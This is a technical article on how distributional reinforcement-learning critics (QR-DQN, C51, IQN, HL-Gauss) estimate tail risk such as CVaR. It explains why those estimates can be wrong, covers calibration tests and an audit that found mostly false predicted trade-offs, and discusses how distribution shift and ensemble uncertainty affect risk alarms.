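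Quantile estimates can also be wrong because they learn from themselves. In an example from Rowland and colleagues, an agent moves at random between a state with reward 2 and a state with reward −1, with γ = 0.9. With two quantiles per state, the upper quantile in the first state learns from its own value and settles where x = 2 + 0.9x, which gives x = 20. An agent would get that return only by staying in the first state forever. This has probability zero, but the critic gives it a probability of 50%. The other estimates bootstrap from this value and become too high as well.

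With 100 quantiles, the distribution as a whole fits very well, but one value remains at 20. One bad value can still matter for a tail monitor, because if the rewards had the opposite signs, the trapped value would be −20 and would be one of the five values averaged in the 5% CVaR.

C51, with its fixed grid of returns, has a more predictable bias. Splitting each shifted value between two grid points preserves the mean but adds variance, so the distribution comes out too wide. On the Atari grid, whose points are 0.4 apart, each split adds at most 0.04 to the variance. With γ = 0.99, these additions can accumulate to 0.04/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 2, a standard deviation of about 1.4, even in a deterministic environment. Quantile critics don't accumulate error this way in such an environment, so Rowland and colleagues suggest preferring them when most transitions are deterministic.

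### How a small average error becomes a large tail error

The usual measure of a critic's accuracy is the Wasserstein-1 distance, W₁, which is the average gap between the true and the learned quantiles over all levels. CVaR at level a averages only the quantiles below a. If the whole gap lies in that part, averaging over it alone makes the error 1/a times as large, so

CVaR error ≤ W₁ / a.

Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, prove a companion bound that uses the root-mean-square gap (the square root of the average squared gap):

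CVaR error ≤ root-mean-square gap / √a.

They state it for costs, where the upper tail is the dangerous one, but it holds for both tails. The two multipliers are 20 and about 4.5 at a = 5%, and 100 and 10 at a = 1%.

The bound with the smaller multiplier isn't always tighter, because it uses the root-mean-square gap, which is never smaller than the average gap. The 20-quantile critic is wrong by 100 on 2% of the levels, so W₁ = 2, and the first bound limits the CVaR error to 40, which is exactly the actual error. The root-mean-square gap is 14.1, so the second bound limits the error to 63. If every quantile were wrong by 2 instead, the first limit would still be 40, but the second would be only 9. The average error is 2 in both cases, which looks small for returns that span 100 units.

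For the endpoint of quantile learning, Rowland and colleagues prove that

W₁ ≤ range of possible returns / (2N(1 − γ)).

With a range of 100, 200 quantiles and γ = 0.99, W₁ could be as large as 25. The first bound then allows a 5% CVaR error of 500, which is five times the range, so it guarantees nothing useful. If everything after the first 10 steps is deterministic, the limit on W₁ falls to 2.4 and the limit on the CVaR error to 48, which is still too large for a useful alarm. These are worst cases, and real errors can be far smaller, but convergence proofs are not evidence that a particular 5% CVaR is accurate.

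Keswani and colleagues seem to account for this problem in their own algorithm. It uses the critic's CVaR to help train a cautious policy, but it sets the strength of the safety penalty from the CVaR of costs in recent episodes, so that errors in the critic don't affect the penalty.

### The smoothed loss does not learn quantiles

The best-scoring version of QR-DQN replaces the pinball loss with a squared loss for errors smaller than a threshold κ, usually 1. Dabney and colleagues introduced this Huber loss because they suspected the pinball loss's sharp corner at zero would limit a neural network's performance. The squared part pulls the estimate away from the quantile and towards an expectile, a related statistic that also depends on how far away the outcomes are. For example, the 50% expectile is the mean, not the median.

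How much this matters depends on the scale of the rewards. In the delivery robot's original units, the estimate at the 5% level is 9.4 instead of 10, which is harmless. If an engineer divides all rewards by 100 to keep the numbers small, the outcomes become 0.1 and −0.9, and no error can exceed the threshold. The estimate at the 5% level then falls to −0.27, or −27 in the original units, although the true quantile is still 10. The lowest of the 200 values rises from −90 to −82.5 in the original units.

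In this one-step calculation, the two errors nearly cancel in the 5% CVaR, which is −49. Bootstrapping makes things worse because the critic treats its expectiles as possible returns. When Rowland and colleagues trained expectiles this way in 2019, the learned spread soon collapsed to zero. The CVaR of a collapsed distribution equals its mean, so it shows no tail risk. Rowland and colleagues also found that the standard Huber loss with κ = 1 distorts the estimates. They found that the error shrinks greatly if the algorithm first reconstructs a set of returns consistent with its estimates and bootstraps from those.

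Few users choose κ with the tail in mind. *A Robust Quantile Huber Loss With Interpretable Parameter Adjustment* (Malekzadeh, Plataniotis and colleagues, 2024) notes that people often choose it by rule of thumb or trial and error, and proposes setting it from the estimated noise in the predictions and targets.

### Crossed quantiles

Basic quantile networks can also output quantiles in the wrong order. *A PyTorch Framework for Scalable Non-Crossing Quantile Regression* (2025) reports that when quantiles are fitted separately in ordinary regression, more than 80% of cases can contain at least one neighbouring pair in the wrong order. The rate may be quite different in a reinforcement-learning critic because one network usually produces all the quantiles.

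When quantiles cross, the CVaR depends on whether the code sorts them. Suppose a critic with 20 quantiles outputs −20 at the 2.5% level, −60 at the 7.5% level, and higher values at all other levels. A program that takes the output at the lowest level as the 5% CVaR gets −20, while one that sorts the outputs first gets −60. Sorting never raises the CVaR and never changes the mean, so someone who looks only at the mean won't notice the problem.

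Several designs prevent quantiles from crossing. Luo's *Policy Learning under Uncertainty and Risk* (2024) represents them as a smooth curve that can only rise. *Deep Distributional Learning with Non-crossing Quantile Network* (Shen, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses non-negative activation functions to keep them in order. These designs ensure that the distribution is valid, but it may still be inaccurate.

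### Too few crashes in the data

As long as the recorded crash rate is at most 5%, the robot's 5% CVaR equals 10 − 2,000 × the recorded crash rate, so an error of one percentage point in that rate changes the CVaR by 20. Even if a critic fit its records perfectly, its CVaR would vary as follows over many repetitions of the data collection.

| Recorded trips | Average 5% CVaR | Standard deviation |
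|---|---|---|
| 20 | −36 | 50 |
| 100 | −47 | 29 |
| 1,000 | −50 | 11 |

Small samples give estimates that are too optimistic on average, because an unlucky sample with many crashes can't push the estimate below −90, but a lucky one can raise it to 10. Even with 1,000 trips, the estimate is still considerably noisy, and a real critic rarely has that many from the same state. It has to generalise from similar states, and with so few crashes it is hard to check whether those states have similar crash risk.

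Adding quantiles improves the resolution but requires more data. *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* shows that, once training is close to its endpoint, the worst error among the quantiles scales roughly with the square root of the ratio of quantiles to updates. Going from 20 to 200 quantiles therefore takes about ten times as many updates for the same accuracy. Updates move the extreme quantiles towards their targets more weakly on average, but those updates are also less noisy. With a constant step size, the estimates keep fluctuating indefinitely, by an amount proportional to the square root of the step size.

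The analysis assumes smooth reward distributions, and the delivery robot's crash penalty of exactly −90 violates that assumption. It also assumes a table with one entry per state, which a neural network doesn't have.

### Choosing actions makes their tails look safer

During training, the tail can keep shifting after the mean has settled, because the changing policy may alternate between actions with equal mean returns but different tails. Engineers can remove this source of error by freezing the policy and training the critic further.

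Choosing the action that looks best introduces a second bias, which freezing the policy doesn't remove. Suppose there are ten streets, all with a true crash probability of 3%, and the critic has records of 100 trips on each. The agent picks the street with the highest estimated mean return, which is the one with the fewest recorded crashes. On average that street has only 0.7 recorded crashes, and in 39% of cases it has none. Its estimated mean is on average 9.3 instead of 7, a modest error, but its estimated 5% CVaR is on average −5 instead of −50.

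Even though the agent does not use the tail to choose a street, it favours streets whose tails look too good, because crashes missing from the training data raise the estimates of both the mean and the CVaR. A monitor that uses the same estimate for the chosen action therefore underestimates the risk. A separate critic trained on other trips would be better, since its errors would not have influenced the choice.

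If the robot keeps learning while it drives, the bias partly corrects itself, because the robot will soon crash on the street it chose. The opposite error can last much longer. A street with an unlucky record looks more dangerous than it is, so the robot avoids it and never makes the trips that would correct the estimate.

An agent that learns only from a fixed set of records gets no new data to correct its estimates. Luo describes how the critic can overestimate the mean return of actions missing from the data, leading the agent to pick them. One remedy, conservative Q-learning, deliberately underestimates the return of those actions. That may improve the agent's choices, but the low estimates are not calibrated estimates of risk. *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (2020) instead combines several quantile critics and truncates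 their predictions.

### Hidden conditions that look like chance

Suppose the pavement is icy on 10% of days, the robot crashes on 30% of its trips on those days, and it never crashes otherwise. Overall, 3% of its trips end in a crash. If the robot's sensors can't detect ice, a perfect critic will predict a 3% chance of a crash every day.

The 3% estimate is calibrated, but it is wrong every day. An alarm with a threshold of 5% never sounds, although the true risk on icy days is 30%. More trips with the same sensors would leave the estimate at 3%. A thermometer might help, because it would let the critic separate the cold days from the others. The critic can't distinguish randomness in the world from information missing from its input, so a wide return distribution doesn't show that the danger is unpredictable.

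### Critics whose spread is not a return distribution

Some critics output probabilities for a row of fixed values, as C51 does, but unlike C51 they don't learn the return distribution. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) trains critics this way because neural networks often learn better from classification than from predicting a number. Its main method, HL-Gauss, calculates a single target number, the reward plus γ times the mean value of the best next action. It then places a bell curve around that number and trains the network to reproduce the curve. The user tunes the curve's width.

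Suppose the delivery robot is in a yard and its next step always takes it to the dangerous street, with no reward or discounting on the way. The scalar target is the street's mean, 7. If the fixed values are 2 units apart, the paper's default setting gives the bell curve a standard deviation of 1.5. The output's 5% CVaR is then about 4, but the true figure is −50. Doubling the standard deviation would lower the output's CVaR to about 1, although the robot's risk would be the same. C51, with a wide enough grid, would instead carry over the street's whole distribution, including the crash.

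The HL-Gauss output does carry some information about risk. If the crash can happen on the next step, some training targets will be near −90 and others near 10, and the network will learn two peaks. But bootstrapping passes back only the mean, so the prediction for the step before that has no peak at −90. If the scalar target were the full observed return of each trip, without bootstrapping, the network would learn a blurred version of the true return distribution.

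These critics have become popular because they can improve performance. Farebrother and colleagues report that HL-Gauss improved performance over ordinary regression by 67% in large-scale robotic manipulation and by 40% in a word-guessing game played by a language agent. *Start Classifying* (2026) uses categorical critics to train language models. An engineer adding a tail alarm to an existing agent may therefore find that its critic already outputs probabilities over returns and was trained with the same cross-entropy loss as C51. The engineer can tell what those probabilities mean only by checking how the training code builds the target.

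## Do learned tails match what really happens?

The simplest check of a critic's 5% quantile is to count how often returns fall below it. An engineer freezes the policy, records the predicted quantile in some state, waits for the episode to end and computes the discounted return from that state. Over many episodes, about 5% of returns should fall below their predicted quantiles. The observed share is the quantile's coverage. *Symbolic Quantile Regression for the Interpretable Prediction of Conditional Quantiles* (2025) uses the absolute coverage error, which here is the distance between coverage and 5%. If 12% of returns fall below the predicted 5% quantiles, the error is 7 percentage points and the critic underestimates the risk of low returns.

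A reliability curve plots the observed share of returns at or below each predicted quantile against that quantile's stated level. A calibrated critic's curve lies on the diagonal. If the predicted distributions are too narrow, too many returns land in both tails, so the curve lies above the diagonal at low levels and below it at high ones. Distributions that are too wide give the opposite pattern.

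Checking the far tail takes many episodes. With 1,000 independent episodes, a correct 5% quantile will usually have between 37 and 63 returns below it, but a correct 0.5% quantile is expected to have only 5. If returns fell below the predicted 0.5% quantile twice as often as they should, a test with a false positive rate of at most 5% would detect the error only about half the time. Using many states from each episode doesn't help much, because states a second apart share almost the same future.

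Coverage can also mislead when returns take only a few values. The delivery robot's true 5% quantile is 10, but 3% of its returns are below 10 and 100% are at or below 10. Neither share is 5%, so even a perfect critic would seem to fail. The test should instead check whether 5% lies between the two shares. Coverage, like the quantile itself, doesn't measure how bad a crash is, so good coverage doesn't validate a CVaR (financial backtests have the same problem).

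### Right on average, wrong on every street

Suppose the robot makes half its trips on a quiet street, where returns are uniform between 0 and 10, and half on a busy street, where they are uniform between −90 and 10. The true 5% quantiles are 0.5 and −85. A critic that cannot distinguish the streets could estimate −80 for both. No returns on the quiet street and 10% of those on the busy street fall below −80, so overall coverage is 5%. But an alarm that sounds when the estimate is below −50 would sound on every quiet-street trip.

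*Composite Quantile Regression With XGBoost Using the Novel Arctan Pinball Loss* (2024) likewise notes that, in quantile regression generally, the calibration error can be low even when the quantiles are correct only on average. Splitting the data into groups, such as streets, reveals some of these errors, unless they cancel again when the groups' results are combined. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) averages absolute coverage errors instead of signed ones to prevent this cancellation.

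The pinball loss, which is used to train quantile critics, can also expose the problem when computed on new returns. For the two streets, the correct quantiles have an average loss of 1.3, while predicting −80 for both gives a loss of 3.4. *CLEAR* (2025) argues more generally that any departure from the true quantile at an individual input raises the expected loss. But even a perfect critic has a loss of 1.3 here, so the loss can rank two critics without showing whether the better one is good enough. It also cannot reveal a danger missing from the critic's input, such as ice that the sensors don't detect.

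Ordinary quantile regression gives little reason to expect good results from these tests. *Colorful Pinball* (2025) notes that it has known weaknesses at individual inputs and can miss even the overall coverage with high-dimensional inputs such as camera images. A running monitor adds a difficulty because it checks the score at every step. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) notes that a forecast can score excellently at each step and still be wrong about whether a path will cross a threshold, because scoring each step separately ignores how the steps depend on each other.

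Measuring the return distribution in a particular state requires running the agent from that state many times. Nobody can do that on a real pavement, but a simulator can save the state and reload it.

### Prasad's audit

In *Auditing the Risk Claims of Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, the November version of the study that supplied the score for comparing two actions, Prasad (2026) used saved states to test trained QR-DQN, C51 and IQN agents. The agents played Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix in MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games on a 10-by-10 grid. Returns are uncertain because the games include random events and the previous action has a 10% chance of repeating.

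The audit tests whether a predicted difference in risk between the agent's top two actions is real. Its score, the excess Wasserstein gap, is the average distance between the two actions' quantiles minus the difference between their means. The gap was 5.7 for the delivery robot's choice between carrying on and calling a human. A positive gap means the critic predicts a trade-off.

For each trained agent, Prasad collected 2,000 different states, ranked them by the predicted gap and audited 49 of them, including 14 from the top 2%. For each of the two actions, Prasad reloaded the state in the simulator 2,000 times, forced that action and then let the agent play until the game ended or 1,000 steps had passed. The returns from these runs gave a measured gap to compare with the predicted one. With five QR-DQN agents per game, the audit covered 735 states.

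Prasad then used two statistical tests to sort the predictions. A trade-off counted as confirmed only if the measured gap was larger than sampling noise alone would produce. Prasad estimated that noise with a permutation null, repeatedly splitting the returns of a single action into two random halves and computing the gap between them. The true gap is zero because both halves come from the same action.

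A prediction counted as refuted only if the predicted gap exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the measured gaps obtained by resampling the returns. A correction for multiple testing limited the expected share of false discoveries to 10%. A state could fail both tests, for example if the predicted gap was too small to refute and the measured gap too small to confirm.

The refutation test detects only overestimated trade-offs. A critic that predicts a small trade-off when the real one is large will still pass, and underestimating may be the worse mistake for an alarm.

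### Two ways to get a wrong answer

Prasad's first two attempts at the audit gave convincing but false results. In the first, copying the simulator also copied its random number generator, so all the supposedly random rollouts replayed the same future and the audit found no real risk anywhere. A game with randomly appearing objects had become perfectly predictable, which revealed the error. Giving every copy a new random seed fixed the problem.

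The second attempt found too much risk. It used a fixed threshold of 0.05, which sampling noise alone could exceed, and counted two-thirds of the predictions as confirmed. The measured gap between two finite samples is above zero even when both come from the same distribution. In one Breakout state with highly variable returns, noise alone produced an average gap of about 0.07 with 200 rollouts, and the gap was above 0.22 in 5% of repetitions. Because the noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of rollouts, the final audit used 2,000 rollouts and a separate noise estimate for each state. It could then detect trade-offs larger than about 0.07 in a typical state.

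### Most of the strongest predictions were false

The audit refuted most of the predicted trade-offs in the top 2% of the ranking, for nearly all combinations of critic and game.

| Critic | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 84% | 84% | 66% |
| C51 | 81% | 95% | 57% |
| IQN | 64% | 79% | 40% |

It confirmed none of the 735 QR-DQN states and none of the 882 states for the other two critics. The correlation between predicted and measured gaps was close to zero throughout.

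Lower in the ranking, the refutation rate was only 5% to 20%, but the critics were not necessarily more accurate there, because small predicted gaps are hard to refute when the measured gap is uncertain. Ranking states by predicted gap also selects for error at the top, where the states are likely to be those with the largest chance noise in the critic.

Prasad checked whether the ranking was informative by shuffling each agent's predicted gaps among its audited states, which keeps the sizes of the predictions but removes any link to the true gaps. The test refuted 81% of the strongest shuffled predictions and 79% of the real ones, so the critics did no better than random placement.

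That comparison is weaker than it sounds, though. If hardly any state contains a real trade-off, a false prediction stays false when moved to another state, and the true outcomes vary too little for the predictions to correlate with them. Prasad accepts that the lack of confirmations is partly due to the games. The audit shows convincingly that these critics predict trade-offs that don't exist, but it can't show from these games that they would fail to predict real ones.

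Agents that scored higher didn't make fewer false predictions. The average Breakout score of three QR-DQN agents rose from 8.6 to 14.4 between 500,000 and 3 million training steps, while their refutation rate stayed between 81% and 88%. Across all 33 MinAtar agents, final score had almost no correlation with refutation rate.

Prasad also audited two public QR-DQN agents trained on full Atari games. The test refuted all 14 of the strongest predictions in Breakout but only 2 of 14 in Seaquest, where the predicted gaps were tiny. The agents had trained without the random action repeats that the audit added, so their predictions could not have described that randomness. New agents trained with the repeats did not reach competitive scores, and a fair test on full Atari is still missing.

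### A corridor with visible gambles

An audit might confirm nothing only because its method can't confirm anything. To rule this out, Prasad built a corridor of ten steps. At each step the agent takes either a certain reward of 0.5 or a gamble that pays 0.5 plus or minus g with equal chance. Both options have the same average, so the true gap is g. The value of g ranges from 0 to 2, and the agent can see it for every step in advance.

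Here the audit confirmed 143 of 147 states (97%), and the other four contained no gamble. The correlation between predicted and measured gaps was 0.92. Ranking actions by the critic's CVaR identified the safer action in at least 99% of the states where one action was measurably safer. In a second version with gambles ranging in size from 0.05 to 0.4, the audit confirmed at least 96% of the real gambles at every size.

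So the network can learn differences in risk, and the audit can find them. But even here, the predicted sizes were wrong. In the second version, gambles with an average measured gap of 0.35 had an average predicted gap of 0.165, less than half as large. A monitor that ranks states by predicted gap would still work, but one that compares the predicted gap with a fixed threshold could miss many of these gambles.

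The corridor is also an easy test because the gamble's reward comes immediately, so the critic can learn the difference between the actions directly from the next reward. For the delivery robot, a turn taken now may lead to a crash many steps later, and the critic has to pass that risk back through bootstrapping. Prasad notes that there are no known correct values to check against for faint risks that depend on the game's dynamics.

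### Does the learned CVaR pick the safer action?

A user may not care how large a gap is if the critic still ranks the two actions correctly. Prasad therefore checked the ranking in the states from the top 2% where the actions' true 10% CVaRs clearly differed. The table shows how often choosing by the critic's CVaR gave the safer action, and then how often choosing the higher predicted mean did.

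| Critic | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 81% / 44% | 34% / 63% | 52% / 48% |
| C51 | 65% / 71% | 28% / 56% | 36% / 57% |
| IQN | 79% / 42% | 51% / 49% | 47% / 73% |

In Breakout, QR-DQN's learned tail was useful. Choices based on it had a CVaR only 0.20 below the best available on average, compared with 1.36 for choices based on the mean. In Seaquest, the same method did worse than chance, and an operator could not have known this in advance.

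Each cell is based on few states, for example 35 for QR-DQN in Seaquest. Coin flips would score 34% or lower about 4.5% of the time, which isn't remarkable among nine combinations. At the 25% CVaR level, however, QR-DQN was right only 24% of the time in Seaquest. Coin flips would do that badly only 0.08% of the time, so the result is hard to attribute to chance.

These results are consistent with the lack of confirmed trade-offs. One action can have a better CVaR because it is better at every quantile, and then its true mean is better too. So some of what the table measures is probably error in the learned means, and the tail may have helped in Breakout because it happened to rank such actions more accurately.

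### Spread where the loss was already certain

The clearest errors came from Breakout states in which the agent could no longer reach the ball. All 2,000 futures gave the same return for both actions, yet the critic predicted wide distributions that crossed, with gaps of up to 0.44. Of the 70 strongest QR-DQN predictions in that game, 14 came from these states.

If the learned distribution still shows spread when a loss is already certain, an operator could misread it in two ways. They might think that the outcome is still open and that the choice of action matters. They might also trust an alarm based on variance, which should stop once the loss is certain but might continue because of an error in the critic. The danger is real in this case, but the same kind of error could also set off the alarm when success is certain.

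This spread must come from training, because the game can't produce it. In *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2020) had warned that the variance of learned quantiles mixes randomness in the outcome with uncertainty from limited training data. They proposed training two networks and using the covariance between their quantiles to estimate the randomness, since errors that the networks don't share should average out.

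In their test, an agent could walk along a cliff, where wind might blow it off, or take a safe path. The cautious agent that used the raw variance took longer to find the safe path and fell more often during training than the one that used the covariance. Prasad's results fit this explanation. When agents trained from other random seeds evaluated the states with the strongest predicted gaps, they reproduced a median of only 3.8% of each gap's size.

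### Attempted repairs

Training an agent to maximise CVaR evidently doesn't make its tail estimates accurate. Prasad trained QR-DQN agents to choose actions by their 25% CVaR, and the audit refuted between 88% and 98% of their strongest predictions.

Averaging the quantiles of five networks did somewhat better, though the strongest predictions were still mostly false. The refutation rate was 81% in Breakout, 98% in Seaquest and 57% in Asterix, compared with 95%, 100% and 95% for one network alone. The audit also confirmed eight Breakout states, the only confirmations in any of the MinAtar experiments.

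The third attempt was isotonic recalibration, which fits a rising curve from predicted to measured gaps on some states and applies it to others. In the corridor it worked well, enlarging the understated gaps and keeping at least 98% of the real trade-offs. In the MinAtar games it lowered the refutation rate to 11–37%, but only by shrinking the strongest predictions to 12–22% of their original size. Prasad concludes that the critics contain no information that rescaling could recover. The objection to the shuffling test applies here too. When nearly all true gaps are close to zero, shrinking every prediction towards zero is correct even for a critic that could recognise a real trade-off.

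Prasad also trained the critics directly on measured returns from some of the audited states. On other states, the average distance between predicted and true quantiles fell from 2.1 to 1.1, so the networks could learn more accurate distributions than bootstrapping had produced. The refutation rate did not improve. The gap is a small difference between two large quantities, and a critic can estimate both much more accurately and still get the difference wrong.

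### Relative and absolute risk

Many monitors check the tail of the return distribution for the action the agent is about to take, rather than comparing two actions. The audit's main results provide little evidence about whether that tail is at the right level.

Suppose the delivery robot can use the left or the right pavement, with a true crash probability of 3% on both. A critic that predicts no crashes on either side has a 5% CVaR of 10 instead of the true −50, so its alarm would never sound. If the critic instead predicts a 30% crash probability on both sides, its CVaR is −90 and the alarm might sound constantly. Each critic predicts the same distribution for both pavements, so the gap is 0 and the audit detects neither error.

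The strongest predicted gaps in Breakout averaged about 0.18. That corresponds to a difference of 1.8 in the 5% CVaR if the second action's whole disadvantage lies in the worst 5% of outcomes, and to a smaller difference if the disadvantage is spread over more of the distribution. An alarm with a wide margin could tolerate either difference.

The audit's only measurement of absolute error is the distance of 2.1 before the extra training. This is more than ten times the typical size of the strongest Breakout gaps, but it comes from all three games, not just Breakout. It also includes errors in the mean, so it doesn't show how far off the tails were.

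The audit is also a single study by one author, on small games with a handful of possible actions. Its code and data are public, so others could repeat it on agents that control a robot's joints continuously, or in tasks where trade-offs between actions are common.

### Other measurements

Haußmann and Kandemir measured absolute calibration for robots that learn to run or hop in the MuJoCo physics simulator. They froze each trained policy, collected its actual returns and counted how many fell within the middle 80% of the critic's predicted distribution. They repeated the count after shifting the predictions and the returns to the same mean. The results for IQN were as follows.

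| Robot | Returns inside the 80% interval | After removing the error in the mean | Predicted spread / true spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5% | 97% | 2.0 |
| Walker2d | 46% | 100% | 4.9 |
| Hopper | 24% | 100% | 11.2 |
| Ant | 27% | 85% | 1.2 |

The intervals were too wide and still missed most returns, because they were in the wrong place. None of the critics tested, including Haußmann and Kandemir's own, captured more than 51% of returns in the interval on any robot. The misplacement comes partly from a deliberate choice to train two critics and bootstrap from the more pessimistic one, which protects the policy from overestimates but shifts the predicted mean.

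On three of the four robots, IQN's mean was too low and its spread too wide. Both errors push the lower tail down, so an alarm based on that tail would mostly err by giving false alarms. Correcting only the mean would still leave the tail too low.

A learned return distribution can have an accurate mean but the wrong spread. *Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences* (2026) trained distributions with several objectives in a simple chain of states and compared them with real returns. Some objectives matched the return distribution well. Another could collapse to a degenerate distribution while its mean remained about as good as the others'.

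Tail errors also appear when language models solve mathematics problems. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) studies models that estimate, partway through a solution, how likely it is to end in a correct answer. For one small language model, quantile regression reduced the average gap between predicted and observed success rates from 48 percentage points to 38. When the quantile estimates were used to set how many solutions to sample, accuracy on competition problems dropped sharply at levels above 80%. The paper attributes this drop to poor calibration in the tails.

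The most favourable results come from simpler learning problems. In *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Groom, Darvariu and colleagues (2026) trained IQN and C51 on returns sampled from known distributions with two, three or four peaks, and both came close to the correct shapes. In a task where the best choice depended on the 90% quantile, both chose correctly in every state. Both also found the policy with the best 10% CVaR in a small machine-replacement problem.

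Groom and colleagues tested critics trained with bootstrapping on a simulated robotic manipulation task. They kept the policy fixed and compared the predictions with real returns for 1,578 pairs of states and actions. C51 was the most accurate, with a typical distance of 12.2 from the true distribution, followed by IQN at 16.7. The critic from *Value Flows* had a distance of 54.2, although *Value Flows* was still a strong method for training agents. These distances rank the critics but don't show whether 5% of returns fell below the predicted 5% quantile. The test also provides little evidence about risks that come from the environment, because the task's dynamics are deterministic.

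The fixed policy may explain part of the difference from the audit. Prasad attributes the false trade-offs to bootstrapping from a policy that keeps changing, and Groom and colleagues held the policy fixed. Prasad did not test whether the false trade-offs would disappear if the policy were frozen while the critic kept bootstrapping.

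## What happens when deployment differs from training?

The critics in the last section were tested in the same simulators they were trained in. Suppose the delivery robot's owner ships it to a colder city, where ice raises the crash probability on an ordinary-looking street from 3% to 30%. The true mean return there is −20 and the true 5% CVaR is −90, but the critic still outputs a mean of 7 and a CVaR of −50.

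Once training stops, a critic is a fixed function from a state and an action to a distribution, so the same input always gives the same output. On a street where the robot never crashed in training, the critic may predict a return of 10 with certainty. It will make the same prediction after ice forms if the icy street looks like a dry one to the robot's sensors.

If the new street does look different, the network has to extrapolate. Training adjusted its outputs only for states in the data, so the predicted return distribution won't necessarily widen in unfamiliar states. Groom and colleagues warn that more expressive critics may encourage overconfidence if people rely on these critics' distributions outside the training data.

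### Changes in states, dynamics, rewards and policy

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates several kinds of shift with a gridworld, where an agent moves from cell to cell towards a target and has to avoid obstacles.

An agent can meet unfamiliar states even when the rules stay the same. In the gridworld, this happens when the agent starts on the right side of the grid instead of at the bottom. The true return distribution for those cells is the same as before, but the critic has had less training on them. More training on those cells would help, and a monitor could in principle detect the problem from the input alone, before anything goes wrong.

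The dynamics change when obstacles that stood still in training move one cell per step in deployment. Any single snapshot of the grid may still look like those from training, so a monitor has to look at the sequence and compare observed transitions with predicted ones. A trading agent has the same problem when a calm market turns volatile.

In the taxonomy's reward change, the penalty for each move rises from 0.0001 to 0.1 and the penalty for hitting an obstacle falls from 10 to 1. The penalty for a collision therefore drops from 100,000 times the penalty for a move to ten times. The grid looks and behaves as before, so an agent can detect the change only from the rewards, which many deployed agents no longer receive.

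Changing an agent's policy after training can make its learned return distribution misleading, even though whoever makes the change knows about it. Hoel and colleagues give an example with two states. In the first, the agent can take a certain return of 0 or go on to the second, where it can gamble or take a certain return of 1. A risk-neutral agent gambles, so its critic learns a wide distribution for going on. If an engineer then switches the trained agent to a low CVaR level, it takes the 0 because the critic's prediction for going on still includes the gamble. But the cautious agent would never take that gamble, and could have gone on and collected the certain 1. An earlier driving study lowered the CVaR level after training in the same way and still reported fewer collisions, so the mistake isn't always harmful.

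### How ignorance gets into the spread

A lack of training data sometimes widens a learned distribution, but not reliably. Suppose the return on a street is always 10, and a critic with four quantiles was never trained on it. The critic might output 6, 9, 11 and 14, with a variance of 8.5, or 4 for all four quantiles, with a variance of 0. Either output would be a guess, so a low variance doesn't mean the critic's estimate is accurate.

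Clements and colleagues proved that the variance of one network's quantiles is a biased estimate of the randomness in the outcome. To see why, imagine many networks that fit the training data about equally well. Write mᵢ for their average estimate of quantile i, and eᵢ for one network's deviation from that average. Then, on average over the networks,

variance of one network's quantiles = variance of the mᵢ + variance of the eᵢ across quantiles.

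The last term is never negative, so ignorance can increase the average spread but not reduce it. It has no effect on the spread if a network's error shifts all quantiles equally.

An ensemble, meaning several critics trained separately, makes it possible to take the two sources apart. The total variance over all members and all quantiles splits exactly into

- the variance over quantiles of the ensemble average, which estimates aleatoric uncertainty;
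- the variance across members at each quantile, averaged over quantiles, which estimates epistemic uncertainty.

With unlimited data the members should agree, leaving only the aleatoric part.

Hoel and colleagues use the same aleatoric term but a simpler epistemic one, the variance of the members' means, which can miss disagreement that matters for a tail alarm. Suppose one of two critics predicts the delivery robot's usual distribution (10 with probability 97%, otherwise −90), while the other predicts a return of 7 with certainty. Both means are 7, so the simpler measure is zero, although the 5% CVaRs are −50 and 7. The quantile-by-quantile measure is 72.75. In this example the aleatoric term is also 72.75, and the two add up to the total variance of 145.5.

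An operator can also directly measure how much critics disagree about the tail. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) computes the mean and standard deviation across critics at each quantile, forms a confidence bound for each quantile, and then combines the bounds into a CVaR. In the power-grid controller from *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, only the epistemic score triggers the fallback. A separate aleatoric estimate describes ordinary risk from fluctuating demand and renewable supply.

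Bootstrapping can make disagreement between networks understate ignorance about the return. Clements and colleagues train their two uncertainty networks on targets from one main network, and they point out that their disagreement measures ignorance about the next target, which is less than ignorance about the whole return. If a familiar yard leads to an unfamiliar street, both networks can learn the main network's guess about the street and agree perfectly in the yard. In Hoel and colleagues' method, each ensemble member bootstraps from its own predictions, so disagreement about the street can also cause disagreement in the yard.

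Critics can also agree and all be wrong. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the extreme case, an ensemble whose members start out identical and therefore never disagree. A shared architecture or learning rule can have a milder form of this effect. The method therefore adds the squared distance between the ensemble's prediction and the training target to the ensemble's disagreement, and uses the sum to choose which past experiences to replay in training. A monitor could compute something similar, but only after the next step, and a single surprising step may just be bad luck. Averaging the members doesn't guarantee an accurate spread either, since Prasad found that a five-network average reduced the false trade-offs without eliminating them.

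### A truck at a blind junction

In 2021, Hoel and colleagues tested both kinds of uncertainty as triggers. They simulated a 12-metre truck that had to cross a junction where buildings hid some of the traffic. Each second, the truck chose to stop, cruise or go. It received a reward of 10 for crossing and −10 for a collision or a near miss. The cars did not react to the truck, which made collisions more common and differences between methods easier to see.

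The backup policy stopped the truck before the junction if there was still room to brake, and otherwise let the agent continue. Five agents of each type trained for 3 million steps and then drove 1,000 test episodes each. The table gives their average results in the kind of dense traffic they had trained in.

| Agent | Handover to the backup | Collisions | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One IQN | Never | 1.7% | 33.0 s |
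| One IQN | Return variance above 9 | 0.5% | 34.7 s |
| One IQN | Return variance above 4 | 0.2% | 39.2 s |
| One IQN | Return variance above 1 | 0.0% | 61.2 s |
| One IQN, trained on the 10% CVaR | Never | 0.2% | 45.0 s |
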